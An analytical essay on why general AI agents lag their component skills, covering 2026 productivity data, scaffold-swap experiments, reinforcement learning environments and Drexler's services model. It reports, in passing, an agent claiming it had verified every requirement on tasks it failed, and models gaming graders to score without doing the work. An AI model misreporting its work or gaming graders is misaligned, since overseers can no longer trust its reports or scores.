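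Frey supports the argument with two studies. In a large study of customer support, where the work was standardized and easy to evaluate, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, with bigger gains for novices. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19% longer when they could use AI. That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the programming agents of late 2026, but it shows how checking and correcting the AI's output can take up the time saved.

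Frey understates how hard it was to adopt computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that large firms needed five to seven years to get the full benefit of their computers, which is hard to explain if users could benefit simply by replacing a library with a search engine. Frey's argument relies on computers as a fairly simple precedent, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's requires adoption to have been slow and difficult.

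The verification tax also has two causes. One is that agents make mistakes, which better agents would reduce. The other is that a named person is answerable for the result. A lawyer whose software gets one filing in a thousand wrong can't tell which one it is, and will keep checking until courts, insurers and clients accept the risk. Frey's remedies, such as audit trails and standards of due diligence, mostly address the second cause.

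### Adoption and productivity in late 2026

American nonfarm business productivity grew a respectable 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, but at only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to the Bureau's figures in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Single quarters are erratic, so the yearly figure is the better guide, and it is below the roughly 3% a year that Frey gives for the computer boom.

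AI may have had little to do with the recent pickup in productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper that mostly uses evidence up to June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small. They think the pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI, though they still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. Frey cites a San Francisco Fed measure of productivity that excludes gains from working people and machines harder, which grew only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025.

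The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers, employs only 1.8% of workers. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.17% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector has long grown faster than the rest, averaging 7.68% a year since 2010, against 1.22%. Output per worker therefore grew about 1.8 times as fast as usual in both the sector and the economy, and whatever lifted the economy as a whole may have lifted this sector too.

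Use of AI is spreading quickly from a low base. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey period ending on October 4, 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six surveys at a time and found that the share had reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and ranged from 21% to 34% among smaller ones.

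Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Bureau keeps changing the question. Before November 2025, it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since October 19, 2026, following an executive order.

Firms that use AI report few effects from it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their employment over six months, 2.3% reported an increase, and 2.0% reported a decrease. Most businesses weren't using AI, so this result is less striking than it sounds.

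*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, less than half a percent a year.

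Companies sound more optimistic when they talk to investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) says firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, even though aggregate data show no clear effect. The researchers examined 490,000 calls, according to Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026).

Executives often see gains by individual workers that don't add up to gains for the company. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) quotes the consultant Brian Elliott as saying that almost every company has had this experience. For instance, AI has made writing code faster without speeding up decisions about what to do with the code. Banks are holding back because they might be liable if a rogue agent buys something with a customer's account.

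Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, says AI has brought "zero financial payoff" outside the technology sector. He points out that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms. This is a crude test, because competition can pass a real gain on to customers through lower prices, and a company in the early dip of the J-curve would report poor results even while it was reorganizing successfully.

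Anthropic blames "the natural resistance to change within organizations" in its IPO filing, though it has an obvious incentive to blame its customers rather than its product. Peck treats software engineering as the exception, since there is little question that AI has changed how programmers work. This exception fits Frey's account, because programmers can often test whether their code works.

### The 2023 argument about "schlep"

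Forecasters argued about these obstacles before useful agents existed. *AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, 2023) is a written debate between Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Each estimated how long it would be until AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people could then do fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. The estimates excluded the time firms would take to automate those jobs once AI could do them.

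Much of the exchange between Cotra and Kokotajlo concerned "schlep", a Yiddish word that people in technology use for tedious engineering and deployment work. Cotra had expected the AI products of 2023 to arrive in 2021. Cotra had overestimated since 2020 how well impressive laboratory results would turn into economic value, and now expected the shortfall to continue. Kokotajlo argued that products take time to refine and to find a market, so their absence doesn't show that the models lack the ability. Kokotajlo also thought that AI companies could skip much of this work when they used agents on their own research, and that a model able to do a remote engineer's job could do most of the remaining schlep as well. Cotra agreed with the last point but expected that the first such systems would take some time to fit into the work.

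They also disagreed about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil thought the right correction was to multiply the whole forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to plans, where people imagine a series of steps and forget what can go wrong, but not to extending a trend on a graph. Kokotajlo could easily imagine success by 2025 and had doubled the wait to get 2027, but saw no case for adding 15 years.

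A commenter objected that schlep might explain why no polished product existed, since a product has to cope with old code and unfamiliar customers, but not why nobody had shown a language model completing even one substantial software project under favorable lab conditions. If models had the ability, the commenter argued, such demonstrations should already exist.

Kokotajlo largely conceded, agreeing that the models of 2023 could not replace 99% of remote jobs "even with a century of schlep". He still thought they could be producing perhaps ten times as much economic value as they were. He compared them to the internet, where many later successes would have run on the hardware of 2000, but people still needed years to found the companies and work out the ideas. The commenter accepted this weaker claim. Schlep could therefore explain why the models of 2023 earned less than they could have,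 but a general agent would still have required better models.

There is now some evidence on several of these predictions. In later comments on *AI Timelines*, Cotra wrote that agents had improved on tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as expected, and that this progress seemed to be reaching real use with only a moderate lag. But Cotra had again overestimated how much people other than programmers would benefit. Cotra had expected an agent that could book flights and restaurants and do simple shopping to arrive before agents could do hour-long programming tasks, and it had not. Erdil conceded that reasoning and usefulness had improved faster than expected, but thought that coherence over long tasks was only "on trend". Kokotajlo revisited a 2023 scenario in which a model that could operate a computer was followed by one trained as an agent, and found that some of its stages had happened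 a few months late.

The commenter said in 2023 that before AI could replace remote workers, it would have to complete software projects that take a skilled person a week. METR's time horizon reached about that length in November 2026. METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects, so this doesn't settle the matter, but there are now demonstrations of the kind that were missing in 2023.

Another test of this view is unresolved. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, predicted that within four years, by late 2027, AI would probably be able to build and run most of his own machine-learning experiments. Erdil thought it would probably take more than 15 years.

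### Slow adoption and slow integration

The 2026 adoption figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the adoption lag. They are much weaker evidence about integration, because national productivity figures can't separate an integration lag from an adoption lag. Separating the two requires looking at people who face few obstacles to adoption.

Someone like Cotra who wants a restaurant booked has no compliance department to persuade and no staff to retrain, and would use a working agent the day it came out. The lack of such an agent when Cotra was writing is therefore better evidence of an integration lag than any of the national statistics. This evidence is imperfect because an agent that spends money also needs the cooperation of banks, which worry about liability.

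Agents became useful quickly in programming, where individual developers can try a new tool without waiting for their company to reorganize. This is evidence against the idea that combining perception, planning and tool use is slow everywhere. But code is unusually easy to test, so integration may still be slow where a machine can't check the work.

*AGI is not a milestone* is less pessimistic about integration than about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a much more competent o3 would need "only engineering improvements and further training", with no scientific breakthrough. But they call learning new skills from experience, without another round of training, an open research problem. Erdil and Cotra had also emphasized how poorly models learned unfamiliar things, and Erdil said that a system that quickly picked up a new type of video game would be a reason to expect AGI much sooner.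 If general agents need this ability and models lack it, a component is still missing, so the integration lag has not yet begun and better assembly of the existing parts won't bring general agents.

The word "complement" makes the inference look stronger than it is. Carollo and colleagues count coding assistants among the inventions that generative AI has prompted, and a hospital's new liability rules would also be a complement. A model developer can build a coding assistant without waiting for any customer to change, while the hospital has to persuade its doctors, insurers and regulators. Electricity took decades to be adopted mainly because it required changes like the hospital's. Agents would face a similar integration lag only if the developer's work were also slow, and the record in programming since 2023 suggests it is not.

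Erdil distinguished the delay in developing the ability from the delay in adopting it. Erdil expected perfect software copies of a productive human, which would need no integration, to take a few years, perhaps as long as a decade, to transform the economy, because people wouldn't start using them immediately. The 40-year forecast was for the ability alone, so surveys of how many firms use AI can neither confirm nor refute it.

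## The view that integration is a short step

People who expect general agents to follow soon after their component skills usually count on one of two developments, neither of which requires customers to reorganize first. Programmers could write a better scaffold around a model that already has the skills, or developers could train the model to combine the skills itself.

### The agency overhang and "unhobbling"

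The argument for scaffolds took shape in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hobbyists had written programs such as AutoGPT, which let GPT-4 write its own next instructions, keep notes and judge whether its last action had worked. *The Agency Overhang*, a forum post from that time, describes language models as already better than people at many short mental tasks but bad at carrying out long plans, an imbalance it calls the "agency overhang". The models seemed to have some planning ability already, because programs like AutoGPT could bring it out by dividing up the work. A modest invention might therefore turn a clever but passive model into a capable agent within weeks or months.

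In the post's argument, the invention that closes the gap could be a new training method instead of a scaffold. As far as the post's author knew, nobody had yet trained a language model to work inside a program like AutoGPT. One commenter who had read AutoGPT's code expected it to plan very well with some small refinements, once models could hold a few times more text.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, widened the argument in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He used "unhobbling" to mean removing an obvious handicap that keeps a model from using ability it already has. If you had to answer a hard math problem with the first thing that came to mind, you would do badly however much math you knew. Early language models had the same handicap until researchers began prompting them to reason step by step.

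Aschenbrenner's examples of unhobbling include large gains. On SWE-bench, which tests whether an AI can fix real software bugs, GPT-4 solved about 2% of problems alone and 14 to 23% inside Devin, an early coding agent. On METR's agent tasks, the raw GPT-4 model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and later training, tools and scaffolds together raised the score to nearly 40%. These figures combine both routes to integration, since much of the gain on METR's tasks came from further training. The 2% is also a very low starting point, because a model that can't run the code it writes can gain a great deal from almost any tool that runs it.

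Aschenbrenner listed three remaining handicaps: models knew nothing about the company they were working for, could not think productively for more than a few minutes' worth of text, and could not use a computer as a person does. He thought fairly small changes might fix the second, perhaps a little training in noticing errors and making plans. He expected something like a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027, and thought it might arrive while firms were still doing the tedious work of fitting weaker models into their operations.

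The commenter's prediction about AutoGPT held up poorly. By mid-2024 some models could hold more than a million tokens (word fragments), over thirty times the amount the commenter had in mind, but Aschenbrenner conceded that they still went wrong on long jobs. Aschenbrenner's own list has held up better. Leading models now reason at length before they answer, and they can operate a computer. But developers achieved the longer reasoning mainly through training, with little help from the scaffold.

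### How feedback and retries help

A scaffold can greatly raise an agent's success rate without improving the model. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. Without retries, it finishes 36% of jobs. If the scaffold shows the model an error message after four out of five mistakes and lets it retry the step once, again with a 95% chance of success, the chance of failing a step falls from 5% to 1.2%, and the model finishes 79% of jobs.

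A stronger model, right 99.5% of the time at each step, gains less from the same retries. Its success rate rises from 90% to 98%. If the job has 200 steps, however, that model goes from 37% to 82%. Better models therefore need less help with a given job, but the help becomes valuable again when people give them longer jobs. (The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and real ones often aren't. A model that misunderstands a tool may misuse it every time.)

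Tools and memory work similarly. A search tool lets the model look up a supplier's name instead of guessing it, and a file of notes saves it from reconstructing what it found an hour ago.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 66 combinations of model and scaffold, then examined ten pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task in two scaffolds. They found 192 points at which something visibly went wrong and the agent responded. In 180 of them, the model began the response on its own. The outcome usually depended on whether the scaffold had reported the failure in a form the model could use.

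In one case, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had to move a text box in an image. It wrote a command for the image editor GIMP but left out the instruction to quit, so GIMP kept waiting for more input. One scaffold, PI, set no time limit on commands. The model received no response, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no image. Another scaffold, openJiuwen, stopped the same kind of command after five minutes and reported a timeout. The model then worked out what was missing, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed in eleven minutes total. It was lucky that the image had been saved, but the model could clearly recover once the scaffold reported the timeout.

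Scaffolds helped much less when the model had to notice the error itself. Kimi, running in the openJiuwen scaffold, failed 45 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line jobs. In 35 of them, it finished by reporting that it had verified every requirement. One task was to design a small game console whose picture had to match a reference exactly. Kimi compared two different frames, got a perfect match and declared success. The scaffold then reminded it to check its work but didn't provide the better test it needed, so Kimi spent seven more turns repeating the same bad comparison. The final picture had 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

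### Experiments that swap the scaffold

If models still had a lot of ability that a better scaffold could bring out, the elaborate scaffolds that AI companies sell should easily beat simple ones. METR tested this in February 2026, partly because people doubted that its own scaffolds showed the models' full ability. It had already measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5, it had used Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose each action and other copies rate the proposals. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models.

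Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The transcripts suggest that one reason is that companies built these products for people who watch and reply, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to answer. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end even after the plan had turned out badly. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex, and that version might have done better.

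In June 2026, Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reported much larger effects. It ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each model tried each question three times in each of three scaffolds. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan and then carry it out in a fresh session. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's interface.

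| Model | Easier questions (points) | Harder questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace predicted before running the experiment that scaffolds would matter less to stronger models. Among Anthropic's models, the prediction held for the easier questions but failed for the harder ones, where Opus's score rose from 56% to 84%. This looks like the pattern in the retry calculation, where a strong model gains little on short jobs and a lot on long ones. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since its scores hardly changed at either level. The Opus gain is also uncertain, because it falls from 28 points to 14 if one counts the spoiled runs as failures.

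In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed public results for 18 models. They found that, in the best cases, moving a model from a general scaffold to one built for the benchmark cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimated that the price usually falls about tenfold a year, so the switch was worth roughly two years of progress. They also predicted scores from the benchmark and the price of a run, which together explained about half of the variation. Adding which scaffold was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used.

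### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. METR compared commercial products with scaffolds that already had a working loop and suitable tools. Gundlach and colleagues mostly measured gains over one particular general scaffold, in which the model does everything, even searching the web, by writing Python code. They warn that their results depend on that choice. Starace's ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor, so some of Opus's 28 points may come from the tools. How the work is arranged still matters for some models. Gemini got 86% of the harder questions right in one of the two scaffolds that shared tools and 75% in the other.

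Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning turned off, to save money, so a scaffold that makes the model plan first could be replacing reasoning that the model would normally do unprompted. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence for this. With reasoning turned off, a small Qwen model lost 11 points in a minimal scaffold and none in two fuller ones. This is only one model on 45 tasks, but the effect would help explain why a bare loop did so well for METR and so badly for Starace.

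The type of task matters too. A coding agent can get nearly everything it needs through a command line and can detect mistakes from failed tests. A GAIA question may require an agent to find an obscure page and read a spreadsheet, so it can fail because of a poor browser. A scaffold's faults are also more likely to do damage in long tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 4, where a task could run for eight hours, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands scaffold and 30% in PI. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60% compared with 49% in OpenHands. It set its own time limits on most of its commands in PI, so it was less exposed to the fault that had trapped Kimi.

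Chance also accounts for some of the differences. Li and colleagues counted one run per task. Liu and Han ran the same model in the same scaffold twice and used the difference between the two runs as a baseline. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. On 45 hard programming tasks, repeating a run changed 13% of the outcomes, switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of tasks, the elaborate Claude Code and the minimal mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

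Liu and Han did find real effects in particular pairings of scaffold and model. OpenCode lowered one Qwen model's score by 8 or 9 points, apparently because it didn't let the model continue when a long response hit the length limit. On the hard tasks, a DeepSeek model scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. Connecting a scaffold to a benchmark badly can lower scores far more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one.

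On programming tasks, score differences between scaffolds have shrunk as models have improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software repair tasks. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Opus 4.5 reached 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, less than a point below its score with a much larger framework. Some papers still report wider gaps, such as the 9.5 points for Opus 4.5 in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Some of that gap could be chance, since Liu and Han cite ten runs of one unchanged setup whose scores differed by as much as 6 points.

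In programming, adding a scaffold to a model did prove to be a short step, and developers seem to have completed most of it. A good model with a command line, visible errors and room to work already gets most of the benefit. Liu and Han mention a test of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, with the model held fixed, that found no significant gain in scores and nearly twice the token use. This is evidence against the hope that the next scaffold will turn today's models into general agents. Larger gains may remain in web research and other work where errors are harder to see.

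The gains that Gundlach and colleagues found also only partly support the view that integration will be quick. Most came from scaffolds built for particular benchmarks, whereas a general agent by definition works in settings it wasn't specially built for. The gains show that the models had unused ability, but also that a person had to do new work for each kind of task to make use of that ability.

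### From pipelines to training on whole tasks

Upgrading the model has recently improved coding agents much more than upgrading the scaffold has. In the same 100-line scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scored 76.8%. Part of that gain came from a generally better model, but developers had also begun training models directly on agents' work.

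*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change from pipelines to model-native agents. In a pipeline, human-written code determines when to call the model and how to use its output. In a model-native agent, the model chooses each action itself and has been trained to make choices that help finish the task. The model still needs a scaffold to carry out its actions, but the scaffold no longer does the planning.

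Agents that operate phones and computers illustrate the change from engineered pipelines to trained models. AppAgent, an early pipeline, read a structured description of the screen and passed it to a language model, which chose where to tap. Mobile-Agent used separate programs to detect objects and read text in a screenshot. UI-TARS replaced these separate parts with one model that learned from recorded examples to choose the next click or keystroke based on the image and its context. Later systems such as GUI-Owl also learned by trial and error. Research assistants changed in a similar way. Google's first Deep Research product ran on an engineered sequence of searches, and OpenAI then trained its o3 model to direct the whole investigation.

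Training the parts together can work better than assembling separately trained ones, because each handover in a pipeline loses information. Suppose a coffee stain covers one digit of the amount on the Harmon Supplies invoice. A separate reading program still has to output an amount, so it passes $4,780 to the planner with no sign that one digit is uncertain. An engineer could add a confidence score, but would have to foresee the need for it and for every other detail that might matter later. A single model that reads and plans still has access to the image when the amount doesn't match the order, so it can recheck the stained digit.

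Joint training also adjusts every step according to the final result. Training a reading program by itself penalizes a wrong postcode as much as a wrong payment, whereas training it on the whole task penalizes the errors that make the task fail.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in good attempts more likely. One common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same task. Say the model tries an invoice batch eight times and succeeds twice. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. (The full method also rescales these numbers.)

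Suppose the model reread the stained digit in both successful attempts and in one failed attempt. The total for rereading is 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25, so training strengthens that habit. The model opened the mailbox in all eight attempts, for a total of 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0, so training neither strengthens nor weakens that step. Nobody had to tell the model to reread the digit, or even think of it. With so few attempts, useless habits will sometimes get credit by luck, and developers need many tasks and attempts to average this out.

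The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If all eight attempts fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that developers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This fits the idea of an overhang fairly well, because training can turn something the model manages once in a hundred tries into something it does routinely, perhaps quickly. But training can't start on a job the model never completes, so developers first have to find easier versions for it to practice on.

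Joint training also needs a way to judge success. Sang and colleagues point out that nobody can score the insight in a research report the way they would score a sum, and that rewarding final answers may teach a model to repeat a falsehood that happened to be rewarded. Perception errors can also still do harm after joint training. An agent that misjudges the position of a button by a few pixels can ruin every step that follows.

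Some of the integration that models learn this way depends on the software they were trained in. Liu and Han cite a finding that models trained on recordings from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Li and colleagues describe similar results from Polar, a system for training models inside existing scaffolds, where the same model gained 0.6 points in one scaffold and 22.6 in another. The large commercial models seem less dependent on a particular scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in Anthropic's own Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in OpenAI's Codex. These models were probably trained in many more settings, though their developers publish too little about training to confirm it.

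### One training environment at a time

Every reinforcement learning task needs a grader and an environment where the agent can practice. For office work, the environment is often a working copy of familiar software. Barber and Denain describe imitations of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, where an agent might look for the cheapest two-bedroom listing or build a table of revenue by region. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000.

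Tom Reed thinks the work of integration undermines the case for a quick arrival of general agents. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that AI systems get good at what they have a chance to practice. Larger models used to bring many new abilities at once, but Reed quotes Zhengdong Wang as saying that "now we put in the work to unlock each one". On this account, developers still have to do integration work for each job, but they now build a special training environment instead of writing special software.

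Mechanize, a company that makes programming tasks for AI developers, describes that labor in *What working at Mechanize is like*. One engineer spends about a week on a task, from the idea to the finished grader. Each task has to expose something important that the best current models can't do. Most of the time goes into making the grader fair and hard to cheat, since models often find ways to score well without doing the work. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, the company predicted that a shortage of realistic environments would soon hold back this kind of training.

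Patel objects that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in teaching them Excel in advance, and if they won't, general AI is not close. He takes the spending on environments as a sign that the AI companies themselves expect their models to keep generalizing poorly.

By a rough calculation, this work could take a few years, a good deal less than electrification did. If general office work consists of 1,000 kinds of job and each needs 100 tasks, making them all at Mechanize's pace would take 100,000 weeks of work, or about 2,000 engineers for a year. People can build the tasks in parallel. At $2,000 a task, the total would be $200 million, and even at $20,000, which Barber and Denain's sources call rare, it would be $2 billion. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2026, so the money is available.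 Quality is the harder problem. Their interviewees said they could find experts, but that managing them and checking their work limited growth. AI already does part of the task-making at Mechanize, which could shorten the job further.

### How far training transfers

The calculation assumes that practice at one job does not help with the next, which is surely too pessimistic. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a 2025 review quoted by Willison (2025) that models trained on many checkable problems had "spontaneously" developed general strategies, such as breaking a problem into steps and going back when something failed. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei made a similar argument, comparing reinforcement learning to early language models, which gained abilities from training on broad text that nobody had taught them separately. Reed finds the comparison weak and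 says AI companies should have better evidence after more than a year of heavy investment.

Mechanize's own examples support transfer more than Reed allows. The company likes to target failures such as a model settling an important design question by itself when it should have asked the people concerned, or ignoring a project's conventions. An engineer may spend a week building a task around one such failure, but the habit it teaches would be just as useful to an agent reconciling invoices.

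Patel's dilemma has a similar gap. Practice in Excel could help a model learn to use unfamiliar software, in which case teaching it in advance would not be pointless. Excel skills might also cover enough of today's office work to matter before models can learn on the job.

Direct evidence is thin and mixed. One of Barber and Denain's sources said math problems are easy to make but transfer less well than other tasks, and another said a good collection of tasks should draw on common skills. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents trained with their scaffold in mind improved on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, while agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse once their tools changed. A more telling test would be to train a model on email, spreadsheets and travel booking, then try it on a purchasing system it had never seen. If it did nearly as well as a model that had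 practiced on that system, developers would need to solve integration only about once, but if it did no better than an untrained model, they would have to solve it job by job.

Reed also argues that many jobs have no record of how people do them, which would be a problem even if skills transferred well. The internet holds vast amounts of code, but what it holds about negotiating a contract or running a company is mostly advice and commentary. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from the commentators. He doubts that a simulation can fill the gap, because an agent also has to learn how customers and rivals will react, and nobody knows that until they do. If he is right, developers would have to put unfinished agents to work in real firms to complete their training.

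If that is right, the integration lag and the adoption lag overlap. Firms would hesitate to use agents that weren't yet dependable, and the agents would stay that way until firms used them. How often this happens depends on the job. A developer can make realistic fake invoices, with stains and split payments, and know the right answer for each one, but it's much harder to simulate a supplier who is deciding whether to keep doing business with a firm.

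## The view that general ability will come as a system of services

Both views so far expect developers to end up with a general agent, but they disagree about how long it will take. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, doubted that anyone needed to build one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described general intelligence as something a large collection of AI systems could have together. Agents would be one kind of product the collection supplied. Drexler called this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

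### How bounded services could cover every task

In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah counts an AI system as a service if it does a particular task within set limits on its running time, its resources and what it delivers. A translation program is a service even if it translates better than any person and draws on extensive knowledge of law and engineering, because it stops once it has translated the text, whereas an agent told to make a company prosper has no set point at which to stop.

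The collection becomes general because making a new service is also a task that services can do. AI researchers choose a problem, choose a range of solutions to search, set an objective, and run an optimization method to find a system that meets it. Drexler expected AI to take over these steps one by one. Suppose the company with the invoices starts importing goods and needs to check customs forms, which none of its software can do. A service that builds services could establish what counts as an error, train a new system or connect existing ones, test the result, and monitor it in use. The company would then have a customs checker, and no one would have had to build an agent that can learn any job.

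The same process could speed up AI research. Services that do research would improve the methods behind later services, including research services, without any single system having to rewrite itself.

A customer could still order a general agent, but Drexler saw little reason to want one. By then the collection of services could do whatever the agent could, and he expected specialized services to do it better, for much the same reason that people specialize in different jobs. If he is right, general ability will arrive gradually as the collection covers more tasks each year, and the integration lag will become many small lags, one for each new service.

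### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation

*How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), by the economist Robin Hanson, distinguishes Drexler's argument, which is about lumpy tasks, from Hanson's own earlier arguments, which were about lumpy innovation. Tasks are lumpy if one system can do many of them much more efficiently than separate systems could. Innovation is lumpy if a single advance brings a large share of the progress. Hanson thinks such advances are rare, so he doubts that one small project could suddenly leap ahead of everyone else.

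Whether AI progress is sudden or gradual doesn't determine whether general ability comes as one agent or as separate services. A single breakthrough could improve every service at once and leave them as separate products. Progress could also be gradual, with a general agent staying slightly ahead of the separate services at every stage.

Hanson compares the size of services to the size of firms. A company tends to do work itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions and is hard to specify in a contract, and it buys the rest. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few enormous firms, but most scholars now think these limits on what a company does itself would keep even unregulated firms from becoming huge. Hanson suspects that people who expect one huge general AI are making the same mistake. He adds that beginners in software tend to overestimate how easily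 they can build large programs with little internal structure.

The analogy with firms points to the right question but doesn't settle it. Firms stay small partly because employees have their own interests and information gets lost between departments, and these problems may be much smaller inside a single AI system.

### Why a single agent might still win

Shah expected services to come first, because developers can build structured systems earlier and with less computing power. But he thought a single agent would then outperform the services at most tasks. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained from input to final result had beaten systems that engineers assembled from parts. Since then, developers of agents that operate phones and computers have also replaced pipelines with models trained on whole tasks.

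Richard Ngo, whose reply Hanson quotes, argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one at a time, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that if several services need the same abilities, merging them may be more efficient. Combining services to handle an unfamiliar task would also take a broad understanding of the world, so the service that did the combining might effectively be a general agent.

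Ngo also noted that people, the only example of general intelligence so far, are individuals with open-ended goals. This is weaker evidence, because evolution favored organisms that survived and reproduced, while AI developers favor systems that customers will pay for. Customers mostly pay for particular results.

In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why nobody would assemble a general agent from the services as soon as they could. Drexler had suggested in his report that a general agent would require conceptual breakthroughs. Shah saw some merit in this, because existing methods produced systems that planned over limited periods, and it was unclear how to extend them to very long plans.

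If Dai is right, a world full of AI services has an overhang, and a general agent could follow soon after the component services go on sale. Recent progress lends support to Dai's view, since agents can now complete software tasks that take an expert about a week. Drexler could fairly reply that a week-long task with a clear end is still a bounded service.

### What the next task costs

Early critics of CAIS paid less attention to the cost of automating one more task. Developers used to train a separate model for each job. They now train one large model, called a foundation model, on a broad mixture of material and adapt it to particular jobs at much lower cost.

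Suppose automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion. The figure is invented and far too high, but it makes the arithmetic easy. Companies would automate the most valuable tasks first and slowly work down the list. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | Total cost with separate systems | Total cost with one adapted model |
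|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
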